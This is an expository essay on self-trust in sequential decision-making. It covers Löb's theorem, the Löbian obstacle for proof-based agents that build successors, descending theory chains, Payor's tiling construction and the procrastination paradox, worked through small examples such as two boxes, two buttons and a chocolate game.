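# Self-trust in decision procedures: how an agent's trust in its own later reasoning affects sequential decisions

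## Choosing in steps, trust in a later self, and Löb's theorem

Self-trust is an agent's confidence in its own later reasoning when it decides what to do now. The subject draws on decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose, and mathematical logic, which has exact results on what a reasoning system can prove about itself. Much of the formal work dates from 2013 onwards and came out of research on computer programs that can rewrite themselves or build other programs. The same problem arises in everyday planning, because anyone who starts a plan with more than one step relies on whoever will carry out the later steps, usually themselves.

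### A choice in two steps

Suppose an agent can either take $70 today and go home, or turn it down and come back tomorrow to two closed boxes, A and B. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. Two twenty-digit numbers are written beside the boxes. If the middle digit of their product is even, the money is in box A, and if it is odd, the money is in box B. The agent has an hour to work out the product and may open one box.

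If the agent opens the full box with probability q, waiting is worth 100q dollars on average, so it beats taking $70 today only if q is above 0.7. An agent that calculates carefully and has q = 0.95 expects $95 from waiting, so it gives up $25 on average by taking the $70. A careless agent with q = 0.6 expects $60, so it loses $10 on average by waiting. An agent that plans to guess instead of calculating has q = 0.5 and should also take the $70.

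All three agents face the same rules and prizes, but the right first act differs because it depends on what each agent will be like tomorrow. In a sequential decision problem like this one, the payoff of a choice now depends on later choices. The agent that makes the next choice is called the later self, or successor. It may be the same agent after a night's sleep, or something the agent builds, such as a program it leaves behind to open the box.

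The usual textbook method is to find the best last act, assume that the agent will perform it, and work back to the first. In the box problem this means setting q = 1, so every agent chooses the boxes, even one that calculates carelessly. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and give tomorrow's calculation no weight until it has a proof that the result will be correct. It then treats its later choice as a guess and takes the $70, no matter how good it is at multiplication.

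Classical theory offers little guidance on where q should come from. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that most standard models of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei, an imaginary video game player. He stands outside the game, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. The survey contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can change herself, so she also needs beliefs about her own future reasoning. When she builds a more intelligent successor, she has power over it because she decides what to build, but it also has power over her because it will outthink her.

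### Three things called self-trust

Self-trust can mean believing that the later self's conclusions are true. In the box problem, this means believing that tomorrow's answer to the multiplication will be correct. An agent can assign this belief a probability, such as 0.95, or it can require a formal proof that any statement the later self derives is true.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a different sense of trust, in which an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first does not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. They add that such a claim only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications. In the boxes example, suppose that q = 0.95 and the only available modification is a device that always opens box A. The device is worth only $50, so the agent leaves its later self alone, even though it expects that self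 to get the sum wrong one time in twenty. If a pocket calculator that is right 99 times in 100 is also available, the agent prefers to give tomorrow's choice to the calculator. It then no longer trusts its later self in this sense, although the later self's arithmetic is as good as before.

The word "tiling" refers to this second meaning. A property of an agent tiles if an agent with that property does not want to change it in its later selves. The image comes from a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Agents approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve further ones, and the design repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor.

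In its third meaning, self-trust is an expectation about value. The agent expects "whatever I choose" to be worth at least as much as the best choice that it can name. Demski and colleagues call this Faith in Argmax, argmax being the option with the highest expected utility by the agent's own estimate. Leaving out the refinements, the condition is

E(utility | I take the argmax) ≥ the largest of the values E(utility | I take a), over all options a.

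The left side of the requirement is the value of a description, "the best option", and the agent may not yet know which option fits it, so the requirement is not the truism it appears to be. Demski and colleagues liken it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. The careful calculator easily satisfies the informal version. Today it values "open A" at $50, "open B" at $50 and "open whichever I settle on tomorrow" at $95.

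The same expectation fails in a game against a predictor. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* considers matching pennies, where the agent calls heads or tails and wins only if the predictor guessed the other side. Suppose the prize is $1 and the predictor always guesses right. An agent that regards the guess as already fixed, and equally likely to be heads or tails, values each call at 50 cents. But it also knows that the predictor will have foreseen its call, so it values "whatever I call" at zero. An agent using evidential decision theory, which treats one's own act as evidence about the rest of the world, avoids this gap because it values heads, tails and "whatever I call" all at zero.

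The difference between the first two meanings is clearest in a problem with two buttons, which Demski and colleagues take from the decision theorist Wei Dai. An agent must press either a red or a green button. Somebody then erases its memory of the press, tells it that it has already pressed once, and asks it to press again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. The agent knows this setup throughout.

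Suppose the agent chooses each press separately, by the expected payoff given its beliefs about the other press, and gives the other press only a 10% chance of being green. Green is then worth 0.1 × $10 = $1 and red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, so it presses red. (The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of green.) The same reasoning leads it to press red the second time. The agent thought the other press would probably be red, and it was. It was also right that a lone green would earn nothing, and it can fully believe its later self's conclusions. But if it is offered a way to wire the second press to green before it makes the first, it should accept, since it can then press green itself and collect $10. So an agent can have true beliefs about a later self whose beliefs are also true, and still want to replace that later self's choice.

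Faith in Argmax also holds in the two-button problem if the agent knows its own estimates, because "whatever I press second" is red, and red is the best single press by those estimates. The agent fails to coordinate two choices, each sensible given the other. So a proof that an agent's later conclusions are true would not by itself show that the agent will leave its later self unchanged. Such a proof is still the natural first thing to ask for, and mathematical logic sets an exact limit on it.

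### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", plus, times and equals, and for logical words such as "not", "if … then" and "for every". Under its axioms, no number comes before zero, no two numbers have the same next number, and addition and multiplication follow their usual rules. The axioms also include induction, which means that if zero has a property, and the next number after any number with that property also has it, then every number has it.

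A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. The main rule lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Checking a proof is mechanical, so a short program can do it. A sentence A is provable in PA, written PA ⊢ A, if some proof in PA ends with A.

PA is consistent if no proof in it ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness is the stronger condition. A sound theory cannot prove 0 = 1, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory might prove false sentences without ever proving a contradiction. An agent that relies on its later self's theorems needs soundness, because a later self with consistent but false beliefs could still open the empty box.

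The language of PA refers only to numbers, but PA can describe its own proofs using a method Kurt Gödel found in 1931. The method assigns a code number to every sentence and to every finite list of sentences. Whether a list is a proof of a sentence then becomes a relation between two numbers, as definite as whether one number divides another. Let □P stand for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of P in PA". P and □P are different sentences. If P is about prime numbers, for example, □P is about the existence of a list of sentences that proves P.

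With this notation one can write down what it would be for PA to vouch for itself. For each sentence P, there is the sentence

□P → P

that is, "if PA proves P, then P". Anyone who accepts PA as sound accepts all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* likewise takes it that everything PA proves is true of the numbers. Whether PA can prove these sentences is another matter.

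### Löb's theorem

The question that led to the answer was about an odd sentence. Gödel had studied a sentence that amounts to "PA does not prove this sentence", and had shown that, if PA is consistent, PA indeed does not prove it, so that it is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence that amounts to "PA proves this sentence". It could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and neither option looks contradictory. Martin Löb settled the matter three years later with a much more general result:

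If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

So PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. In those cases the conditional adds nothing, since anything implies a sentence already proved. This seems odd at first, because "if I prove it, then it is true" sounds like the least a reasoner could claim about its own methods. One would expect it to hold for every P, without any commitment as to whether P is true.

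The proof relies on three facts about □ that Löb isolated, called the provability conditions. They hold for all sentences A and B.

- (a) If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. A proof is a finite object, and PA can carry out the check that it is a proof.
- (b) PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one writes the first after the second and adds the line B.
- (c) PA ⊢ □A → □□A. This is (a) again, now as a theorem inside PA.

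Condition (a) applies only to sentences that have a proof, so it is not the same as "PA ⊢ A → □A", which would mean that every truth is provable.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that for any property expressible in arithmetic there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence, by its code number, has the property. The trick is the one that lets a programmer write a program that prints its own source code. For a given P, choose the property "if PA proves it, then P". The lemma then supplies a sentence L with

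PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P).

In words, L amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then P". Now assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. The steps, each of them a theorem of PA, are these:

1. L → (□L → P). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from step 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → P), from step 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from step 3 by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □P, from steps 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from step 6 and the assumption □P → P.
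8. L, from step 7, because step 7 is exactly the right-hand side of the equivalence.
9. □L, from step 8 by (a).
10. P, from steps 7 and 9.

Only step 7 uses the assumption, which lets us pass from "P has a proof" to "P". Steps 1 to 6 hold for any P, true or false, and show only that if L has a proof, then P has one. If L had been about truth instead of proof ("if this sentence is true, then P"), step 7 would have needed no assumption, and the argument would have proved every sentence. That version is Curry's paradox. The version about proof avoids the paradox because step 7 does need the assumption, and by Löb's theorem that assumption is provable only when P is.

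Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If PA proves that H is equivalent to □H, then it proves □H → H, and so by the theorem it proves H. Since H is equivalent to its own provability, it is also true. Löb also showed that the theorem can be stated and proved within PA: PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence "PA is consistent" is "not □⊥". Since "not A" means the same as "if A, then ⊥", "PA is consistent" is the sentence □⊥ → ⊥, an instance of □P → P. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives a more concrete form of this step, in which "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, then by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥. Hence, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

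This also gives an example of a consistent but unsound theory, namely PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof of PA's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is unsound because the new axiom is false.

The limit on soundness is broader than the limit on consistency. Consistency is the instance of □P → P in which P is a contradiction, and PA cannot prove it. PA also cannot prove □P → P for any other sentence P that it does not prove, even if P is true. The same limit applies to any stronger theory with a finite or mechanical list of axioms, because Löb's proof uses only the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, which hold for those theories too. A stronger theory may prove that PA is sound, but it cannot prove □P → P about its own proofs for any P that it does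 not already prove.

Löb's theorem bears on agents because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presents a primer by Patrick LaVictoire. The "five-and-ten problem" in *Embedded Agency* shows how quickly an agent can run into this self-reference. A program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It has access to its own source code and spends a long time searching for proofs about what its options lead to. If it finds a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0", it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

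Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Call the sentence P and suppose it is provable. Given enough time, the program will find the proof and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because "I take the $10" is false and a conditional with a false first part counts as true. So if P is provable, P holds. The program's source code is public, so PA can reproduce this argument, and PA ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

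More thinking time will not help the agent, and every line it has proved is true. The harm came from a seemingly empty conditional about its own proofs.

### Trust without prediction

It seems that an agent could get around Löb's theorem by proving its later self's conclusions in advance. PA proves □P → P whenever it proves P, so an agent that worked out today what its later self will conclude, and proved each conclusion, would not need a general guarantee that its later self's conclusions are true. In the boxes example, it could do the multiplication tonight.

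That works, and it makes the later self's reasoning unnecessary, because an agent that has done the sum tonight only has to remember which box to open tomorrow. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers wanted a machine that played better than they did, so they had to give up knowing its moves in advance. Instead, as Yudkowsky (2016) describes in *Vingean reflection*, they reasoned about how the program searched through possible continuations and arrived at a well-founded, abstract belief that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* observes that as we grow more confident in a chess program's strength, we become surer that it will win and less sure of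 its next move.

The Vingean principle requires that theories of self-trust not make trust in a later self depend on predicting its exact choices. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote that the future passes beyond our understanding once it contains minds greater than ours. In the formal work, according to Arbital, the agent may refer to its successor's observations, internal states and actions only through quantifiers such as "every" and "some". For example, the agent may reason that every act its successor takes will be one the successor has found to be good, but not that the successor will take act number 17 and that act number 17 is good.

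Vinge was writing about minds greater than ours, and Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, likewise call for reliable reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the reasoner. The principle also applies to an ordinary later self, which is the same agent tomorrow and no more intelligent. Tomorrow's agent will have spent an hour on the multiplication, and today's agent could predict the exact result only by doing that work now. When the later choice is trivial, it takes little computation to predict, and the principle has little force.

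It also rules out some solutions that otherwise seem to work. For instance, the agent could choose its complete policy at the outset, fixing its response to every situation it might face in a single calculation. This solves the two-button problem, since the agent compares "green, green" with "red, red" directly. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it is built. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust, and because no realistic agent can think through every situation beforehand.

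So an agent has to approve later conclusions that it has not yet drawn. If it acts only on proofs, it must prove □P → P for sentences P that it has not proved, which Löb's theorem rules out when the later self uses the same proof system. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Granting the later self full trust creates another problem, the procrastination paradox, in which each agent in an endless chain leaves a task to the next and none of them ever does it.

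## Why an agent that acts only on proofs distrusts its later self

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft on tiling agents. Their agent acts only after proving that the act meets its goal. No real agent could follow so strict a rule, but the rule lets us state exactly what the agent must establish before it hands a decision to its later self. It must prove that its later self can be trusted, and even a probability of 0.9999 is not enough.

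### What the agent would have to prove

One common design for such an agent combines a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes acts, each with a supposed proof, and the verifier checks the proof and performs the act only if the proof is valid. The suggester can therefore use any method, including guesswork.

W(b) stands for the sentence "act b would meet the goal". In the boxes problem the goal is to get the $100, so W(open A) is "the middle digit of the product is even" and W(open B) is "the middle digit of the product is odd". The argument has four premises.

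1. Today's agent performs an act b only if it has a PA proof of W(b).
2. The later self follows the same rule, with the same goal and the same proof system.
3. Leaving a choice to the later self is also an act, so today's agent needs a PA proof that doing so would meet the goal.
4. Today's agent does not know which act the later self will choose, so the proof has to cover every act that the later self might choose.

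The last premise is the Vingean principle.

Today's agent can get most of the way. It knows the later self's source code, so it can prove that the later self will perform b only if PA proves W(b), that is, only if □W(b). What it wants is W(b) itself. The missing step is

□W(b) → W(b), for every act b that the later self might choose.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves W(b), then W(b)" for a given act b only if it already proves W(b). This limit is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could therefore cover all the options only by proving that each would meet the goal, which would leave nothing to decide. In the boxes problem, it would need to prove both that the money is in box A and that the money is in box B.

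Doing the multiplication tonight does not remove the problem. Suppose the agent proves tonight that the money is in box A. PA then refutes W(open B), so for box B the missing step amounts to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. The agent knows which box is full, but it cannot prove that tomorrow's self, searching freely for proofs, will not find one that points to the empty box. To be certain, it must either predict the search or take the choice away from its later self, for example by leaving a note that says "A" and a rule to follow the note.

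Löb's theorem makes it difficult for an agent to approve proofs it has not seen. An agent that is shown a proof can check it and then derive the conclusion itself. It can also approve some later selves whose answers it does not yet know. For example, if tomorrow's self could only do long multiplication and open the box that the result points to, today's agent could approve it, because PA proves that long multiplication gives the right product for any two numbers. The difficulty starts when the later self may act on any proof it finds, and an agent that will meet unforeseen problems needs that freedom.

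A time limit is also a partial solution. In an hour, the later self can find proofs only up to some length, say k symbols. For any particular sentence P and number k, PA does prove "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P", because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. If one of them proves P, then PA proves P as well. If none does, the conditional holds because its first half is false. But an agent using this method would have to search through every proof its later self could find, which is far more work than the later self would do.

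### Theories that get weaker at every handover

PA cannot prove every sentence of the form "if PA proves P, then P", but a stronger theory can. Let PA₁ be PA with all these sentences added as axioms. If PA is sound, the added axioms are true, so PA₁ is sound too. An agent that acts on PA₁ proofs can approve a later self that acts on PA proofs. As before, it proves that the later self performs b only if PA proves W(b). By the added axioms, it concludes that the later self performs b only if W(b) is true.

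The same construction gives PA₂, which justifies trust in PA₁, then PA₃, and so on. An agent can now approve a later self as long as that self uses a theory one level down. Suppose the agent starts with PA₇ and hands over to a later self once a day. Tomorrow's self uses PA₆, the next uses PA₅, and after seven handovers the agent is down to plain PA and cannot approve one more day of an agent like itself.

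Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end of the chain. Suppose an agent's theory contains PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and all the rest. It can approve a later self that uses any one of them, but it has to pick one. If it picks PA₁₀₀₀, a thousand handovers remain after that. The agent must therefore decide at the first handover how long the chain can last, which is a strange requirement for an agent that only wants to keep working.

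Each later self can also prove less than the one before, although one would hope it could prove more. For example, PA₁ proves that PA is consistent, and PA does not. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, expect a generally intelligent AI to want to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact most of the time. In the descending chain, an agent uses up a level even if it only corrects a misprint in its code or continues to the next day unchanged, because it cannot approve a successor that uses its current theory.

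Fallenstein and Soares give their agents an axiom that later selves with the same theory are trustworthy, and show that it is too powerful, although it looks reasonable. More careful theories avoid the descent but run into the procrastination paradox.

### Quit, continue or explode

A toy problem shows what distrust can cost, and how much it can depend on details that ought not to matter. An endless row of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, play a game in turn. Agent n has three options:

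- Quit ends the game and pays 0.
- Explode ends the game and pays −10.
- Continue pays 2^−n, plus whatever agent n+1 gets.

If every agent continues, agent 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, counting an endless game as worth the whole sum, and agent n gets 2^(1−n). If agent 0 continues and agent 1 explodes, agent 0 gets 1 − 10 = −9. So an agent should continue if no later agent will explode and quit if one will, and it never has a reason to explode itself.

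The agents choose by looking for proofs. Each has a short list of payoffs, from highest to lowest. For each payoff u, it goes through the three acts in a fixed order and checks whether PA proves that the act yields at least u. It performs the first act for which there is a proof. Suppose the agents have as long as they need to find out whether a proof exists, and agent n's list consists of 2^−n and 0. The designer still has to choose the order of the acts.

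Suppose the order is Explode, Continue, Quit. Agent n+1 first asks whether PA proves that exploding yields at least 2^−(n+1). PA can prove that exploding yields −10, so the answer is no as long as PA is consistent. The answer is the same when the agent later asks whether exploding yields at least 0. Before it runs out of questions, it will find that quitting yields at least 0, so it will not explode.

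Claim 1 is that agent n quits all the same. The proof goes as follows.

1. An inconsistent theory proves everything. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that exploding pays at least 2^−(n+1), and agent n+1 would explode at its first question. PA can prove this conditional, because it concerns a known program.
2. So a PA proof that agent n+1 does not explode would give a PA proof that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem there is none.
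3. If agent n+1 did explode, agent n would get at most −9 by continuing. So a proof that continuing pays more than −9 would also be a proof that agent n+1 does not explode. There is no such proof either.
4. Agent n therefore gets the answer no when it asks whether continuing pays at least 2^−n, and again when it asks whether continuing pays at least 0. It also gets no for exploding, and no for quitting at 2^−n. The first yes is for "quitting pays at least 0", so it quits.

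Agent 0 ends up with nothing. It would have had 1 if it had continued, because agent 1 would then have quit, and 2 if all the agents had continued. The same result holds for other lists whenever agent n considers some payoff above −9 and no higher than 0, and agent n+1 starts by asking whether exploding yields some amount above −10.

Now suppose Continue comes first and everything else stays the same. Claim 2 is that every agent then continues, forever. Let S be the sentence "every agent continues".

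1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. From S, PA can work out that continuing pays agent n the amount 2^(1−n), which is more than 2^−n. So for every n, PA proves that continuing pays agent n at least 2^−n.
3. That is the first thing agent n asks about. Every agent gets the answer yes and continues, so S holds.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the agents' source code and basic facts about proofs, so PA can reproduce them. Hence PA ⊢ □S → S.
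5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ S.

Since the proof exists, the agents find it and continue, so agent 0 gets its 2. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from trusting its later selves in general, but here it lets the agent trust a particular sequence of them.

The same argument fails at step 3 if Explode comes first, because each agent then considers exploding before continuing. To prove that the agent moves on to consider continuing, PA would need to prove its own consistency.

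Putting Quit first also works, for a different reason. Each agent first checks whether PA proves the absurd claim that quitting yields at least 2^−n. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this claim and the agent would quit, which does no harm. If PA does not prove the claim, then PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, and so it has no false proofs about exploding. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that no agent explodes. It follows that continuing yields at least 2^−n, and every agent continues.

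| Act that each agent asks about first | What it would do if PA were inconsistent | Does PA prove that no agent explodes? | What the agents do | Payoff to agent 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explode | Explode | No | All quit | 0 |
| Continue | Continue | Yes | All continue | 2 |
| Quit | Quit | Yes | All continue | 2 |

None of these agents would ever explode, and all of them use the same theory and the same payoffs. Yet whether an agent can trust the next one depends on what the next one would do if arithmetic were inconsistent, which hardly anyone believes it is. A designer could repair this game by making the agents ask about a harmless act first. I would not base a general account of self-trust on that repair, because the designer would have to know in advance which acts are harmless in every situation the agents will face.

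### Believing in one's own soundness without proving it

People trust their own reasoning every day without a proof that it is sound, so the obstacle may come from a bad definition of trust. The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* defends this view. A formal system consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them. Whether its conclusions are true depends on what the symbols refer to, and no rule inside the system can determine that. In the post's example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its own rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a real game.

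The post's author concludes that any agent that acts on its reasoning must already hold an unproved belief that the reasoning is sound. Because this "metalogical" belief concerns the proof system, whoever uses it, today's agent can accept its later self's PA proofs on the same grounds as its own, and the obstacle disappears. The author accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 draft, and denies only that they bear on trust.

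The main critic in the comments asks what the agent does with this belief. One possibility is that the agent adds "PA is sound" to its axioms. The post warns that this would make the theory inconsistent, but the critic replies that this happens only if the new axiom asserts the soundness of the whole enlarged theory, including the axiom itself. Adding only the soundness of PA gives a harmless theory, PA₁. However, an agent that uses PA₁ can trust later selves that use PA, but not later selves that also use PA₁. The other possibility is that the agent doesn't use the belief in its reasoning, in which case it makes the same decisions as the agent in the 2013 draft.

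The author replies that the later self's other beliefs do not matter, as long as it produces valid PA proofs. Both agents can hold the metalogical belief, provided they accept only PA proofs from each other.

This works for one handover, but the difficulty returns with two because the proposal adds only one level to the descending chain. In the boxes problem, today's agent believes that PA is sound, and tomorrow's self will open a box only on a PA proof, so today's agent can turn down the $70. Now suppose tomorrow's self may leave the boxes to the self of the day after. The obstacle prevents tomorrow's self from justifying that with a PA proof, so it has to use its belief that PA is sound. Its decision then rests on PA₁, and today's agent, which believes only in the soundness of PA, has no grounds to approve it. If today's agent insists that tomorrow's self act only on PA proofs, tomorrow's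 self cannot delegate at all.

The critic calls the axioms that drive an agent's actions its "aliefs" and the axioms it explicitly endorses its "beliefs". A consistent agent that acts only on proofs always acts on more than it can endorse, so it cannot endorse a later self that acts the same way.

The critic later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, and that the 2013 draft says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. That seems right, but a better definition still needs an agent that can use it. The post comes closest to describing such an agent when it suggests that an agent should be less than certain of its belief in soundness, test that belief against the world and revise it when it fails, but this agent no longer acts only on proofs. Stuart Armstrong had already noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to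 agents that reason with probabilities, though Demski and colleagues observe that he did not show that such agents tile.

### Giving up an axiom of belief

Löb's theorem applies equally to "believes" or "knows" if those words have the same properties as "provable". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that in the standard logics they do. Write BP for "the agent believes P". The usual logic of belief, known as KD45, includes these principles:

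- Distribution: if the agent believes "if P, then Q" and believes P, it believes Q.
- Necessitation: the agent believes every theorem of the logic.
- Positive introspection: if the agent believes P, it believes that it believes P.
- Consistency: the agent never believes a contradiction.

Distribution, necessitation and positive introspection are the three provability conditions restated for belief. Löb's theorem therefore holds for belief if the reasoner can also form sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P". People understand such sentences without difficulty.

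The result is a contradiction. Consistency amounts to B⊥ → ⊥. By necessitation the agent believes this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also believes ⊥, which consistency forbids. The problem is worse in S5, the standard logic of knowledge. One of its axioms is that whatever the agent knows is true, and with Löb's theorem this implies that the agent knows every sentence. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in Jaakko Hintikka's weaker logic of knowledge and in a system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

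He proposes relaxing the axioms and offers two logics of knowledge and belief designed to avoid the crash. He keeps self-reference because a logic without it would not describe human-like reasoners, and he treats distribution and necessitation as fixed features of this family of logics. He is also unwilling to drop the axiom that whatever is known is true without a philosophical defence, which he leaves for later work. That makes positive introspection the obvious axiom to relax, and it is easy to give up as a claim about people, since we often believe things without noticing that we do.

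An agent that acts on PA proofs cannot drop positive introspection, because its beliefs are PA's theorems and □P → □□P is itself a theorem of PA. Even for a different kind of agent, dropping positive introspection does not bring back self-trust. An agent with full self-trust would believe "if I believe P, then P" for every P, including a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬BL, "the agent does not believe this sentence".

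1. B(BL → L), by self-trust.
2. B(L → ¬BL), by necessitation, from the way we chose L.
3. B(¬BL), by distribution from steps 1 and 2, because BL would lead to its own denial.
4. BL, from step 3, because L is equivalent to ¬BL.
5. B(BL), from step 4 by necessitation.
6. B⊥, from steps 3 and 5.

No step uses positive introspection, so an agent that gives it up still cannot believe that its beliefs are true in general, though those beliefs can be consistent. The derivation also applies to knowledge, where the truth axiom and necessitation supply step 1. A logic of knowledge that keeps those two, along with distribution and free self-reference, is therefore contradictory even without positive introspection.

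### Proving that a proof will exist

A more promising approach changes what the agent has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a small game from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. In the game, a computer program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it is given, as its successor. Call a program good if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes too, and so does every successor that those accept, and so on down the chain. A good program therefore accepts only good successors.

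The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is good. If PA is sound, a program of this design really is good. But it will not accept a copy of itself. To do so it would need a PA proof that it accepts only good successors, which means a proof of

□good(Y) → good(Y), for every program Y.

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. PA refutes good(Y), so the conditional for this Y is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

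Payor replaces "good" with a slightly different property, here written good*. A program is good* if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor Y that it accepts, PA proves that Y is good*. The new program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves good*(Y). For it to be good* itself, the following has to hold:

□good*(Y) → □good*(Y), for every program Y.

This is trivially true and PA proves it, so the program accepts its copy. The new design needs only a proof that each later successor will come with its own proof, whereas the old design needed a proof in advance that all later proofs would be right.

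The definition of good* mentions good*, but only inside "PA proves that …", and the diagonal lemma permits that kind of circularity. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that all solutions to the definition are equivalent. This led one reader to withdraw an objection that the definition might have many solutions, so that the program would trust exact copies but reject variants built on a different solution.

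The new program also accepts the old design and every successor that the old design accepted. But it cannot accept a slightly different program, one that accepts Y when PA proves that PA proves good*(Y). To do so, it would need a proof of □□good*(Y) → □good*(Y) for every Y. When Y refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that only if it also proves □⊥, its own inconsistency, which a sound theory does not prove. *Working through a small tiling result* presents the method as brittle and closely fitted to its problem, and credits the basic idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

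What the program can prove gets weaker with each generation. It can prove that a successor Y it has examined takes the chocolate. About Y's successors it can prove only that PA proves they take it, and each further generation adds another "PA proves". Concluding that they all do take the chocolate requires assuming that PA is sound. The designers can make that assumption and conclude that every good* program is good. The program never draws that conclusion, because its rule does not require it. This is close to what the critic of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* was asking for, a definite design that relies on an unproved belief in soundness. But the belief belongs to the designers, who use it when they choose the rule.

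The same change keeps the agents from quitting for no good reason. Suppose quitting is always acceptable, exploding is never acceptable, and continuing is acceptable if the next agent performs only acts that PA proves acceptable. Each agent considers Explode, Continue and Quit in that order and performs the first that PA proves acceptable. PA does not prove that exploding is acceptable, so agent n considers continuing. It sees from the next agent's rule that the next agent performs only acts that PA proves acceptable, so it continues. It no longer needs to prove that PA is consistent. But the rule ignores payoffs, so agents that considered quitting first would quit.

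In the chocolate game, every program has to take the chocolate itself, so none can leave the goal to a successor. Suppose instead that the goal were for some program in the chain to eventually press a button, and that a program counted as acceptable if it either pressed the button or accepted only successors that PA proves acceptable. A program that waits and accepts its own copy would then count as acceptable, and so would the copy.

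## Full trust in later selves and the button that is never pressed

A program that waits and accepts its own copy passes Payor's test because the test does not require a proof that anyone will press the button. Letting an agent wait only if it can prove that some later agent will press does not fix this if the agents trust each other fully. Every agent can then prove that a later one will press, and none of them presses. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

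### Every agent has a proof

Agents 0, 1, 2 and so on take turns in an endless sequence. They share the goal that some agent press the button at least once, at any time. On its turn, agent n either presses the button or builds agent n+1 and leaves the decision to it. Agent n+1 may be agent n with its code unchanged. An agent presses by default and waits only if it has a proof that some later agent will press. This rule looks cautious because the default action, pressing, always meets the goal.

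Let P(n) mean "agent n presses" and F(n) mean "some agent later than agent n presses". Agent n uses a theory Tₙ that includes PA, and the agent has as long as it needs to find out whether Tₙ proves F(n). So P(n) holds exactly when Tₙ does not prove F(n). Full trust means that, for every sentence A, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A". Agent n can then reason in Tₙ as follows.

1. Agent n+1 either presses or waits.
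2. If it presses, some agent after n presses, so F(n) holds.
3. If it waits, then by its rule Tₙ₊₁ proves F(n+1).
4. By trust, F(n+1) is true, so some agent after n+1 presses. That agent also comes after n, so F(n) holds.
5. Either way, F(n) holds.

Agent n now has its proof, and it waits. The same five steps work for every n, so no agent ever presses.

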